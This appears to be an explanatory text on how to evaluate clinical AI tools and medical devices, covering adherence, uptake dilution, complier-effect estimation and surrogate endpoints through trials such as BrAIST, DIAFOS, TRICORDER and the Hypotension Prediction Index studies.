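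The trial measured answers to written scenarios and recorded no patient outcomes. The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25. Someone with real symptoms might try harder and could describe them in more detail, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, which suits people who search the web.

Researchers have since tested a newer product, ChatGPT Health, on written cases rather than with real users. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately, according to Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of such tests contributes to the failures they record. If so, a scripted test can make a chatbot look either better or worse than it is.

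The models in the trial are now several generations old, so its percentages should not be applied to current chatbots. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models audited in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) include GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, all newer than GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but could not say whether people using them would do better too. A model that asks about missing symptoms before giving advice could recover some of what participants left out, and repeating the trial with current models would measure how much.

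## Adherence: whether the tool or device is used

Outside a usability test, a clinician may never open a decision tool, or may read its advice and decide otherwise. A patient may leave the recommended brace in a cupboard. Researchers need a separate measurement for each of these losses:

- **Uptake** is the share of eligible occasions on which clinicians use a tool. A doctor who sees 40 breathless patients and examines 10 of them with the AI stethoscope has an uptake of 25%.
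- **Clinicians' adherence** is the share of a tool's recommendations that clinicians follow, such as the alerts that AI Consult gives in Kenya.
- **Patients' adherence** is how far patients use a device as intended, for example the hours a day they wear a brace compared with the hours prescribed.

Adherence can be high on one measure and low on another. For example, a therapist who consults the brace program only when unsure may use it rarely but nearly always follow its advice, while the patients wear the resulting braces for half the time they should.

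### How researchers measure use

Software can log every time someone opens it, but measuring uptake also requires counting the eligible occasions, which is harder. A log can show that a doctor used a device 13 times in a year, but not how many patients the doctor should have used it on, or whether the doctor read the result.

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed published studies of uptake. *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, a protocol for a later review, reports that they found uptake of 34.2% and expected the true figure to be lower, because researchers are more likely to report uptake when it is high.

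To measure clinicians' adherence, researchers compare the tool's recommendation with what the clinician then did. Agreement can overstate the tool's influence, because a clinician who had already chosen the recommended option counts as following the advice. Researchers can avoid this by recording the clinician's choice before showing the recommendation, then checking whether it changed. Some recommendations are wrong and clinicians should reject them, so perfect adherence isn't the goal.

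The cheapest ways to measure patients' use of a device are diaries and questionnaires. *Technology for monitoring everyday prosthesis use* (Chadwell, Diment and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why such reports are inaccurate: people misunderstand the questions, forget what they did, and give the answers they think will please. Clinicians' estimates can also be inaccurate. In one small study that the review covers, prosthetists both overestimated and underestimated how active their patients were, compared with readings from sensors in the artificial legs.

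Sensors avoid these problems but have limits of their own. A temperature sensor inside a brace or shoe records body heat, which shows when somebody was wearing it but not whether the straps were tight. A step counter on an artificial leg shows how much the person walked on it, but not how well or why. Step counts also vary between devices. In a study of 50 people with below-knee amputations, a Fitbit counted fewer steps in daily life than StepWatch, a research device worn at the ankle. Chadwell and colleagues found 60 studies that monitored artificial legs in everyday use, and most measured activity only by counting steps.

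Sensors show large gaps between prescribed and actual use. *I do what I want* describes 104 adolescents with braces for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine. Their doctors had prescribed an average of 16.5 hours of wear a day, but heat sensors recorded an average of 12.9. The study included only patients with at least six months of sensor data, so it may have missed patients who gave up early.

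### BrAIST: braces for scoliosis

Doctors long disagreed about whether a rigid trunk brace stops scoliosis from getting worse. *Effects of Bracing in Adolescents with Idiopathic Scoliosis* (Weinstein, Dolan and colleagues, 2013) reports the BrAIST trial, which tested such a brace and involved no AI. The patients were 10 to 15 years old, still growing, and had curves of 20 to 40 degrees. Treatment succeeded if a patient finished growing before the curve reached 50 degrees, the point at which surgeons usually recommend an operation. This X-ray measurement is a surrogate for avoiding surgery.

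Most families refused randomisation, so the researchers also admitted patients who chose their own treatment. The final analysis covered 116 randomised patients and 126 who had chosen. Among the randomised patients, treatment succeeded in 38 of 51 assigned to a brace (75%) and 27 of 65 assigned to observation (42%), an odds ratio of 4.11 (95% confidence interval 1.85 to 9.16). For every three patients braced, one more stayed below the threshold for surgery. The trial's safety board stopped it early because the brace was working.

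The researchers told patients to wear the brace for at least 18 hours a day. A logger inside it recorded the temperature every 15 minutes, and a reading of 28°C or more counted as wear. In the first six months patients averaged 12.1 hours a day. Treatment succeeded in 41% of the quarter who wore the brace least (up to six hours a day), about the same as the 48% among patients without a brace. It succeeded in 90% to 93% of those who averaged 12.9 hours a day or more.

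An earlier heat-sensor study by Katz and colleagues, which the *2016 SOSORT guidelines* cite, found a similar pattern. Curves did not progress in 82% of patients who wore the brace for more than 12 hours a day, compared with 31% of those who wore it for less than seven hours.

Nobody randomised how many hours patients wore the brace, so the extra hours may not have caused the extra success. Weinstein and colleagues warn that the type and flexibility of the curve and the design of the brace could affect the comparison. For example, a stiff curve might make the brace painful to wear and also be more likely to get worse whatever the patient does.

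People who follow instructions also tend to differ in other ways from people who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s, about 15% of placebo patients who took most of their capsules died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who did not. The capsules contained no drug, so the difference must have come from the patients.

The randomised comparison in BrAIST does not have this weakness. It shows that prescribing a brace works, even when patients wear it for two thirds of the prescribed time. The sensor data make it plausible that more wear would work better. They also help to explain why earlier studies, in which researchers rarely knew who was wearing the brace, had conflicting results.

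Weinstein and colleagues also compared all 242 patients by the treatment they received, whether it was randomly assigned or chosen, and found a smaller adjusted odds ratio of 1.93 (1.08 to 3.46). The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But families may also be more likely to choose a brace when they fear that the curve will get worse, which would make bracing look less effective than it is. Letting people choose their treatment can also bias a comparison the other way.

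### DIAFOS: pressure-optimised shoes for diabetic feet

In BrAIST the brace worked even though patients did not always wear it as prescribed. In the DIAFOS trial, which also involved no AI, a better device made no clear difference overall. Dutch researchers randomised 171 people with diabetes who had lost feeling in their feet and had recently recovered from an ulcer on the sole. Everyone received custom-made shoes, and technicians modified one group's shoes until sensors inside them showed lower pressure at the riskiest spots. These changes reduced peak pressure by about 20% compared with the other group.

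The researchers put a temperature sensor in every custom-made shoe a patient owned and a step counter on the ankle for one week. They combined the two to calculate the share of the patient's steps taken in the shoes. This is a better measure than hours of wear, because a shoe protects the foot only while the person is walking. They defined high adherence as at least 80% of steps, a cut-off chosen before the analysis.

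| Patients with a new ulcer within 18 months | Pressure-optimised shoes | Usual custom-made shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone as randomised | 33 of 85 (39%) | 38 of 86 (44%) |
| High adherence | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Everyone else | 24 of 50 (48%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |

The overall odds ratio was 0.80 (0.44 to 1.47), a range that runs from a large benefit to moderate harm. Among patients with high adherence, it was 0.38 (0.15 to 0.99).

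This adherence result is more convincing than the one for hours in BrAIST, because it compares people who wore modified shoes with people who wore unmodified ones just as consistently. But randomisation does not ensure that these two groups were otherwise similar, since they include only the patients who wore their shoes for at least 80% of their steps, 41% of the modified-shoe group and 51% of the other. The week of sensor measurement also came at least three months into the trial, so patients whose ulcers returned early may not have been measured.

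The bottom row of the table, calculated by subtraction, is another reason for caution. If the modified shoes help only when people wear them, everyone else should show little or no difference. Instead, that group had more ulcers with the modified shoes. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but chance could also have exaggerated the benefit in the row above.

The researchers concluded that shoes need to both lower pressure and be worn regularly. *An integrated personalized assistive devices approach*, the protocol for a later trial called DIASSIST, is based on the same view.

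An insole that warns its wearer about high pressure is closer to a decision tool, because it works only if the wearer responds. *The efficacy of custom-made offloading devices for diabetic foot ulcer prevention* describes an 18-month trial of such an insole by Abbott and colleagues. The rate of new ulcers was 71% lower with the system, and 86% lower among people who wore it for at least 4.5 hours a day. But the trial recorded only ten ulcers, six in the control group and four in the insole group, so one or two more would have changed both percentages a lot.

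### TRICORDER: the AI stethoscope in general practice

The TRICORDER trial shows what happens when it is clinicians who stop using a device. Kelshiker and colleagues let clinicians decide whether to use the AI stethoscope. Each of the 96 practices in the AI arm received one training session and a stethoscope for each consulting room. Clinicians installed an app on their own phones and paired it with the device. A 15-second recording then gave a yes-or-no result for each of the three heart conditions, and a local guideline set out what to do after a positive result.

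The research team expected uptake to be a problem. The protocol included a review after six months and a minimum threshold of five recordings per practice per month on average. If use fell below that threshold, the team could repeat the training, move devices to other practices or connect the system to patients' electronic records.

The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations over the year, or about 13 each. The average was 11 per practice per month, more than twice the alarm level. Yet the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently after 12 months. A minority of enthusiastic practices probably did most of the examinations, and an alarm based on the average could not detect this. According to Imperial College London, use declined in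 some practices because the device added steps to routine appointments and did not connect well with record systems.

*The Lancet* published the results in early 2026. The AI practices recorded 1,342 new diagnoses of heart failure (1.9 per 1,000 registered patients), and the 109 control practices recorded 1,984 (2.3 per 1,000). The trial's own analysis, which presumably also allows for differences between practices, gave a rate ratio of 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02). The device did not increase early diagnosis by general practitioners or reduce diagnosis in hospital either.

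The result is not due to the trial having too few patients. The protocol aimed to detect a rise of about a quarter, from 0.62 to 0.79 diagnoses per 1,000 patients a year, but the upper end of the interval is an increase of only 2%.

### The patients whom doctors examined with the device

The public first heard a different result. In August 2025 the researchers presented the trial at a cardiology conference, and news reports said that the AI stethoscope doubled the detection of heart failure. As StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) explains, the trial had already finished by then, and only the analysis differed. The conference analysis compared patients whom doctors had examined with the device with similar patients from the other practices:

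| Condition | Rate ratio for a new diagnosis | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 | 1.28 to 4.26 |
| Irregular heart rhythm (atrial fibrillation) | 3.45 | 2.24 to 5.32 |
| Heart valve disease | 1.92 | 1.09 to 3.40 |

Because doctors chose whom to examine, these figures are biased, and the bias can be large. Suppose a doctor uses the device on 100 breathless patients, ten of whom have undiagnosed heart failure, but not on 900 other patients, nine of whom have it. Even if the software gave random answers, heart failure would be ten times as common among the patients examined. Statisticians call this confounding, because a third factor, the doctor's suspicion, affects both who is examined and who is diagnosed.

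The researchers tried to correct for this by matching each examined patient with a similar one from the control practices. But a doctor might use the device because a patient looked grey or struggled with the stairs, details that no database would include. The control patients had all had a face-to-face appointment, but not necessarily a heart examination, so someone who came about a rash could serve as a match. The researchers could also link records for only about half of the examined patients.

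Such comparisons are valid only if no unrecorded factor affects both use and outcome. *Analysis approaches to address treatment nonadherence in pragmatic trials with point-treatment settings* lists this as the key assumption, and it seems unlikely to hold in a general practice.

The same objection applies to the shorter time to diagnosis that Hinze reports among examined patients. More use would also have led to more false positives. According to the British Heart Foundation, two thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have it after a blood test or heart scan.

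### The dilution formula

A tool can affect only the patients it reaches, so its effect across a whole trial is smaller than its effect among users:

overall effect = uptake × effect among users

Suppose doctors in each arm of a trial would diagnose 100 patients with heart failure without a new tool. In one arm, doctors use the tool on a fifth of patients, who would account for 20 of those diagnoses. The tool raises diagnoses in this group by 50%, from 20 to 30. The other 80 diagnoses stay the same, so with 20% uptake the total rises by only 10%, from 100 to 110.

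The trial then has to be much larger, because the number of patients needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference. If the gain is five times smaller, the trial needs about 5 × 5 = 25 times as many patients.

| Uptake | Gain among users | Overall gain | Patients needed, compared with full uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 × |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 4 × |
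| 20% | 50% | 10% | 25 × |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 100 × |

Losses along the pathway multiply, so several moderate ones can leave uptake low. If therapists open the brace program for half of their patients and follow 60% of its recommendations, and two thirds of those patients wear the brace, then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.67, or 20%, of the patients the program could help wear a brace it recommended. Getting therapists to open the program for all their patients would double uptake and cut the required trial to about a quarter of its size. This is probably cheaper than recruiting four times as many patients.

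The formula is exact only if the patients for whom the tool is used would otherwise have had the same rate of events as everyone else. If doctors use the tool on the 20% of patients who account for 60% of the diagnoses, a 50% gain among them becomes a 30% gain overall. The overall gain depends on the share of events that would have occurred among these patients without the tool, so low uptake can matter much less when use is well targeted.

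We can use this version of the formula to check whether the two TRICORDER results fit together. A ratio of 2.33 is a gain of 133%. If the overall gain was at most 2%, the upper limit of its interval, the patients whom doctors examined with the device could have accounted for no more than 1.5% of the expected diagnoses (0.02 ÷ 1.33). But they made up about 1.8% of registered patients, and doctors had picked them because they had symptoms, so their share of expected diagnoses was probably several times larger. The ratio of 2.33 is therefore probably too high. A gain of 28%, the lower limit of its interval, would be compatible with a share of up to 7%. The device may well help the patients doctors use it on, but by less than the headlines suggested.

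### Estimating the effect on people who use the tool

A health service deciding whether to buy a device needs to know the diluted effect, because its own clinicians will also use the device imperfectly. If the device is already available, a doctor deciding whether to use it needs to know the effect of actual use. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* calls the health service's question pragmatic and the doctor's explanatory.

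The complier effect offers an answer to the explanatory question that still relies on randomisation. It is the device's effect among compliers, the people who would use it if a trial offered it and would not otherwise. Nobody can identify compliers individually. As *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* explains, a control patient who doesn't use the device might be a complier or might be someone who would have refused it even if offered.

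Randomisation lets researchers work out the group's results without identifying its members. Suppose a trial offers a brace to 1,000 people and not to another 1,000. Of those offered it, 200 wear it.

| People who fall during the trial | Would wear the brace if offered (200) | Would not wear it (800) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace offered | 24 (12%) | 64 (8%) | 88 (8.8%) |
| Brace not offered | 36 (18%) | 64 (8%) | 100 (10%) |

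Researchers can observe the whole top row but only the total in the bottom row. Chance formed the groups, so the control group should also contain about 800 people who would have refused the brace. These people go without it in either group, so about 64 of them should fall. That leaves 36 falls among the 200 who would have worn it. The brace therefore cuts their risk from 18% to 12%, or 6 percentage points. The shortcut gives the same answer:

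complier effect = overall difference ÷ difference in use = (10% − 8.8%) ÷ 20% = 6 percentage points

In this example, the people with the worst balance were the most willing to wear the brace. In the top row, 12% of wearers fell and 8% of non-wearers did, so comparing the two groups would have suggested that the brace causes falls.

Researchers often do the calculation in two stages. They first predict each person's use from their randomly assigned group, then relate the outcome to the predicted use. In the simplest case, this gives the same result as the division above.

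The method replaces the assumption that users and non-users are alike with several others. The device must be offered at random, and the offer must change how many people use it. There must be nobody who would use the device only if it were not offered to them, which is easy to accept if the control group cannot get it. One person's or practice's assignment must not affect another's outcome.

The most demanding assumption, which *Instrumental variable methods for a binary outcome* calls the "exclusion restriction", is that the offer of the device affects the outcome only through its use. Decision tools can easily violate this assumption. TRICORDER's training session, for example, could have made doctors more alert to heart failure in patients they never examined with the device. The protocol gives this as a reason for counting every type of heart failure, although the software detects only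 one.

Devices that people wear for part of the day raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide how many hours count as use. If the cut-off is 12 hours and a patient who wears a brace for eight benefits a little, the calculation attributes that gain to the patients above the cut-off and overstates what the brace did for them.

The estimate also becomes unstable when few people use the device. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* points out that it cannot be calculated if nobody complies. Suppose the patients examined in TRICORDER accounted for 5% of the expected heart failure diagnoses. Dividing both ends of the trial's interval (14% fewer to 2% more) by 0.05 gives a range from 280% fewer to 40% more, although a fall of more than 100% is impossible. At that level of uptake, the calculation sets a rough upper limit on the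 benefit among users but cannot show whether there was any.

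## When an intermediate measure can stand in for a patient outcome

A trial can end too early to show whether a tool helps patients, even if every clinician uses the tool and every patient follows its advice. Researchers often have a good reason to stop early. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HER2-positive breast cancer, a type driven by a growth-promoting protein. It takes about six years for 20% of patients to have a recurrence or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. A trial that uses recurrence as a surrogate for death could therefore report results in about half the time.

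An intermediate measure can stand in for a patient outcome only if a treatment's effect on the measure reliably predicts its effect on the outcome. A correlation between the measure and the outcome is not enough to establish this.

### How a better measurement can go with worse health

Suppose 1,000 patients have major surgery without a new drug, and 1,000 similar patients have it with the drug, which keeps their blood pressure up. The numbers are invented.

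| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low blood pressure | 400 | 200 |
| Kidney injuries among them | 80 (20%) | 50 (25%) |
| Patients without low blood pressure | 600 | 800 |
| Kidney injuries among them | 30 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| **All kidney injuries** | **110 (11%)** | **130 (13%)** |

The drug halves the number of patients with low pressure. In both groups, kidney injury is 15 percentage points more common among patients with low pressure. Yet 20 more patients have a kidney injury with the drug than without it. The drug prevents low pressure in 200 patients, which prevents 30 kidney injuries (15% of 200). But it also narrows the blood vessels of the kidney, which raises every patient's risk by five percentage points and causes 50 injuries.

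In this example, low pressure damages kidneys. If it were only a sign of frailty, correcting it would not protect patients. The 200 patients whose pressure the drug corrected would still have a 20% risk, and the total would stay at 110 even if the drug had no side effects.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome even when the two are perfectly correlated. For example, each extra point of blood pressure might go with exactly one extra point of kidney function in both the treated and control groups. If the drug raised blood pressure by five points but also directly reduced kidney function by eight, kidney function would fall by three overall.

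A drug can improve an intermediate measure and still harm patients. Patients who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats. The FDA approved both drugs for that effect, but a later randomised trial found that more patients died on them than on placebo.

A surrogate can also fail to predict patient outcomes when doctors act on its result. Some women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and doctors then check the removed tissue for remaining cancer. If they find any, they may prescribe stronger drugs. A first drug that clears fewer tumours may therefore lead to the same survival as one that clears more, because more of its patients get the stronger drugs after surgery.

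### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition in 1989. A measure is a surrogate for an outcome if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, set out four conditions for checking this in a trial:

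1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the patient outcome.
3. The surrogate is related to the patient outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome does not depend on the treatment.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the fourth condition is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

The fourth condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they had does not improve our prediction of the outcome. The invented drug meets the first three conditions but fails this one. Among patients with low pressure, 20% have a kidney injury without the drug and 25% with it. Among patients without low pressure, 5% have one without the drug and 10% with it. If the drug affected the kidneys only through blood pressure, the rates with and without it would match within each group.

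The conditions are hard to use. The second requires a trial that has already shown an effect on the patient outcome, and by then nobody needs the surrogate. The fourth requires proof that a difference is absent, but a small trial can miss a real difference. Testing the fourth condition also means comparing patients grouped by something that happened after randomisation. That comparison is unfair because a patient whose pressure stays low despite the drug may be sicker than one whose pressure is low without it.

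Researchers tried to relax Prentice's fourth criterion by calculating the proportion of the treatment's effect that disappears after adjusting for the surrogate, which should be nearly 100% for a good surrogate. In two ovarian cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, it was 134%, which makes no sense as a proportion. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice".

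### Comparing effects across trials

The usual approach now is to combine many randomised trials and ask two separate questions. The individual-level question is whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The trial-level question is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Answering the second takes a regression with one point for each trial:

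1. For each trial, calculate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the patient outcome.
2. Plot the trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate along the horizontal axis and the effect on the outcome up the vertical axis.
3. Draw the straight line that fits the points best.
4. Calculate R², the share of the variation in outcome effects between trials that the line accounts for.

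An R² of 1 means that the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome exactly, and an R² of 0 means that it doesn't help predict it at all. For the knee, each point on the plot would be a trial of an insole or a walking programme, with the change in knee load on one axis and the change in pain on the other.

The 2022 review by Buyse and colleagues gives several results from cancer trials:

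| Surrogate | Patient outcome | Trials (patients) | Trial-level R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer left at surgery, breast cancer | Time without a recurrence, progression or death | 12 (11,955) | 0.03 |
| Time without recurrence or death, HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 8 (21,480) | 0.85 |
| Time without progression or death, advanced bowel cancer, older trials | Survival | 10 (1,744) | 0.98 |
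| The same, with newer trials | Survival | 22 (16,762) | 0.46 |

In the first row, women whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery did much better afterwards, with a hazard ratio of 0.44 for recurrence, progression or death. But how much a treatment raised the share of women whose tumours disappeared was almost no help in predicting its effect on those later events. The women who responded may have had less dangerous cancers to begin with. Some defenders of the measure say the 12 trials were too few and too varied, which is a fair reason to doubt the 0.03. It doesn't justify relying on the individual-level result instead, because that result doesn't measure whether a treatment that makes more tumours disappear also reduces later events.

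The two bowel cancer rows suggest that a surrogate can become less useful over time. In the older trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few effective drugs left, so delaying progression also extended survival. Later, more patients had good treatment after progression, which weakened the link between delayed progression and longer survival.

Even an earlier reading of the same measurement can be a poor surrogate. The 2000 paper by Buyse and colleagues also analysed a trial in macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision, and asked whether the change in eyesight after six months could replace the change after a year. They treated each of 36 centres as a small trial and found an R² of 0.69 between centres and 0.48 between individual patients, which they judged too low. The centres had at most 18 patients each, so the estimates are rough. Still, they are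 a reason for caution about software that chooses a brace from one session of walking.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Even a high R², such as 0.85, does not show how much improvement in the surrogate is enough. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, therefore proposed calculating the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict a nonzero effect on the patient outcome.

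Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated it from ten trials with 10,255 patients who had early bowel cancer. The surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The line through the ten trials was

ln(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × ln(hazard ratio for recurrence or death)

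Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns a ratio of 1 (no effect) into 0 and a beneficial ratio into a negative number. If a new drug has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for recurrence or death, the logarithm of that ratio is −0.223, and the formula gives −0.196 for death. That converts back to a hazard ratio of about 0.82, so the predicted benefit for death is nearly as large as the benefit for recurrence or death.

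That prediction is uncertain, so the researchers surrounded the line with a band that should contain 95% of future trials. For a small effect on the surrogate, the band includes both benefit and harm to survival. The threshold is a surrogate hazard ratio of 0.93, where the band first excludes "no effect on survival."

A new trial's hazard ratio for recurrence is also an estimate, so its whole confidence interval needs to lie below 0.93 to support a claim that patients live longer. Suppose a trial finds a ratio of 0.85 with an interval from 0.76 to 0.95. The drug clearly delays recurrence, but the trial does not support a claim of longer survival because the interval extends above 0.93.

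The threshold can depend heavily on a few trials. In advanced bowel cancer it was 0.86, but leaving out one 150-patient trial that found unusually large benefits lowered it to 0.77. The researchers looked for a fault in that trial that would justify excluding it and found none.

IQWiG, which assesses treatments for Germany's health system, uses both figures. *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis* describes its rule, which uses the correlation r (in a simple regression, the square root of R²). IQWiG accepts a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for r is above 0.85, and draws no conclusion from it if the upper end is below 0.7. In other cases, it uses the surrogate threshold effect. The rule is strict enough that one of the best surrogates in cancer medicine would fall in the middle category. For HER2-positive breast cancer, the R² of 0.85 has an interval that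 starts at 0.67, which corresponds to an r of 0.82.

### When there are too few trials

The regression describes treatments that researchers have already tested. A drug that works in a different way can have side effects the earlier drugs lacked, and then the regression can't reliably predict its effect on patients. A decision tool adds a complication because it changes who gets a treatment and when, rather than the treatment itself. New tools also seldom have a dozen trials from which to fit a regression.

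Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, doubt that the regression works for cancer screening. They simulated trials in which the surrogate was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage and the outcome was death from cancer. In one version, screening saved lives only by finding cancers earlier, so the surrogate was perfect, but the correlation between screening's effects on the surrogate and on deaths was only 0.61. In another version, screening found some cancers at an earlier stage, but those patients were just as likely to die as if doctors had found the cancer late. The correlation was still 0.41, even though the surrogate was useless.

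The second result probably reflects chance. A trial arm that happens to include more people with cancer will have both more advanced cancers and more deaths. Analysts can correct for some of this if they have every patient's record, but those records are no longer available for many of the old screening trials.

A measure can predict outcomes in every past trial and then fail in a new setting. In a set of similar screening trials, for example, those with higher uptake would have larger falls in cancer deaths, so uptake would look like an excellent surrogate. But a new programme could have very high uptake and still do no good if people with positive results waited too long for a diagnosis.

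Sasieni and colleagues prefer causal reasoning. Researchers list the ways a surrogate could mislead and run a study to check each one while the main trial continues. This is more practical than waiting for dozens of trials, and it may be the only option for a new tool. But it depends on someone anticipating how the surrogate will mislead, and nobody did so in time for encainide and flecainide.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

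Hypotension (low blood pressure) during surgery is usually defined as a mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, below 65 millimetres of mercury. The Hypotension Prediction Index, software from Edwards Lifesciences, analyses the shape of the pressure wave and scores the risk of hypotension in the next few minutes from 0 to 100. The anaesthetist can then give fluid or a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) before the pressure falls.

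The idea comes from large observational studies in which patients with longer and deeper periods of hypotension had more kidney injuries after surgery. For the tool to work, it has to predict hypotension, and preventing hypotension has to protect patients.

Hatib and colleagues introduced the algorithm in 2018 and reported an AUC of about 0.95 for predicting hypotension 15 minutes ahead. Critics argued that the choice of cases had inflated this figure. The developers compared periods leading up to hypotension with periods when pressure stayed well above hypotensive levels, and left out much of the data in between.

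Suppose that at 100 moments in a day's operations a patient's blood pressure is 70, and that it drops below 65 after 20 of them. If the evaluators leave out the other 80 moments, an alarm that goes off at 70 looks right every time, though in the operating theatre it would be wrong four times out of five.

In *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (2025), Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias affects how reliably the index predicts hypotension compared with blood pressure itself. They cite a 2024 observational study by Mulder and colleagues, which found that the index and a simple blood pressure threshold predicted hypotension equally well.

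A warning no better than the pressure reading could still help if it made anaesthetists act sooner. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues tested this at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all with experience of the system. They randomised 958 patients having major abdominal surgery who were at least 65 or had other serious illnesses, and analysed the 917 with complete kidney data. In one group, an index score above 80 prompted the anaesthetist to give fluid or drugs under a set protocol. In the other, anaesthetists worked as usual, without the index.

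| Within 7 days (kidney injury) or 30 days (other results) | With the index (459) | Usual care (458) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury | 28 (6.1%) | 32 (7.0%) |
| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Deaths | 5 | 4 |

The risk ratio for moderate or severe kidney injury was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Anaesthetists did respond to the tool, giving vasopressors to 89% of patients in the index group and 77% in the other group.

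The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 19,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 7% to 6%. The original trial also did not record blood pressure during surgery or how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol, so it cannot show whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

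Kidney injury is partly a laboratory measure. The researchers counted it as moderate or severe if the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, had more than doubled or the patient had passed very little urine for 12 hours. A patient may not notice either change. Five patients in each group needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys. That is closer to a patient outcome, but it happened far too rarely to compare the groups.

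*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2026) combined eight smaller trials with 1,534 patients in total. Patients whose anaesthetists used the hypotension prediction index spent less time with low blood pressure, but there was no significant difference in kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.64 to 1.13), complications (1.10, 0.83 to 1.46) or deaths (0.96, 0.32 to 2.83).

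The interval for kidney injury is compatible with a worthwhile benefit, but the interval for complications gives little reason to expect one. The blood pressure result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose that analysis after the fact and the trials had a high risk of bias. The staff treating the patients knew whose care used the index.

Da Hora Passos, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, suggest several reasons why less hypotension might not mean fewer kidney injuries. Hypotension may be a sign of a weak heart, severe inflammation or a difficult operation, any of which can harm the kidneys on its own. Vasopressors raise arterial pressure but may not restore blood flow inside the kidney. Hospitals that already control blood pressure well may gain little from an earlier warning. The first two explanations match the two ways the invented drug could fail.

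### Trials of the blood pressure target

If preventing low blood pressure protects patients, aiming for a higher pressure should help even without a warning system. Two large trials published in JAMA in October 2025 tested this without using the index. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* summarises both.

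IMPROVE-multi randomised 1,142 patients having major abdominal surgery at 15 German centres. For half, the anaesthetist aimed for the patient's own average night-time blood pressure, measured before the operation. For the others, the target was the routine 65 mmHg or above. Within a week, 34% of the first group and 31% of the second had died or had a kidney injury, heart injury or cardiac arrest. The difference was not significant (relative risk 1.10, p = 0.31).

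PRETREAT, conducted at two Dutch centres, measured a patient outcome, disability six months after surgery. Patients answered a World Health Organization questionnaire on which higher scores mean more difficulty with everyday life. In the proactive group, a prediction model sorted patients by their risk of hypotension, and the anaesthetist aimed for a blood pressure of at least 70, 80 or 90 depending on that risk. Average scores were 17.7 in the proactive group and 18.2 with usual care. The team had planned for 5,000 patients but stopped after 3,247 because further recruitment was very unlikely to show a benefit.

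In an editorial on both trials, Legrand, Lamontagne and Pirracchio concluded that using drugs to reach higher targets does not improve the outcomes that matter to patients. This weakens the case for the index, but it does not show that hypotension is harmless. Both trials mainly tested pressures above the usual minimum, while the index is meant to keep patients from dropping below it. An earlier trial, INPRESS, did find less organ dysfunction after surgery when doctors set individual targets. The target used in IMPROVE-multi might have been wrong, since its researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown night-time pressure to be the best pressure under anaesthesia.

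### MASAI and the cancers that screening misses

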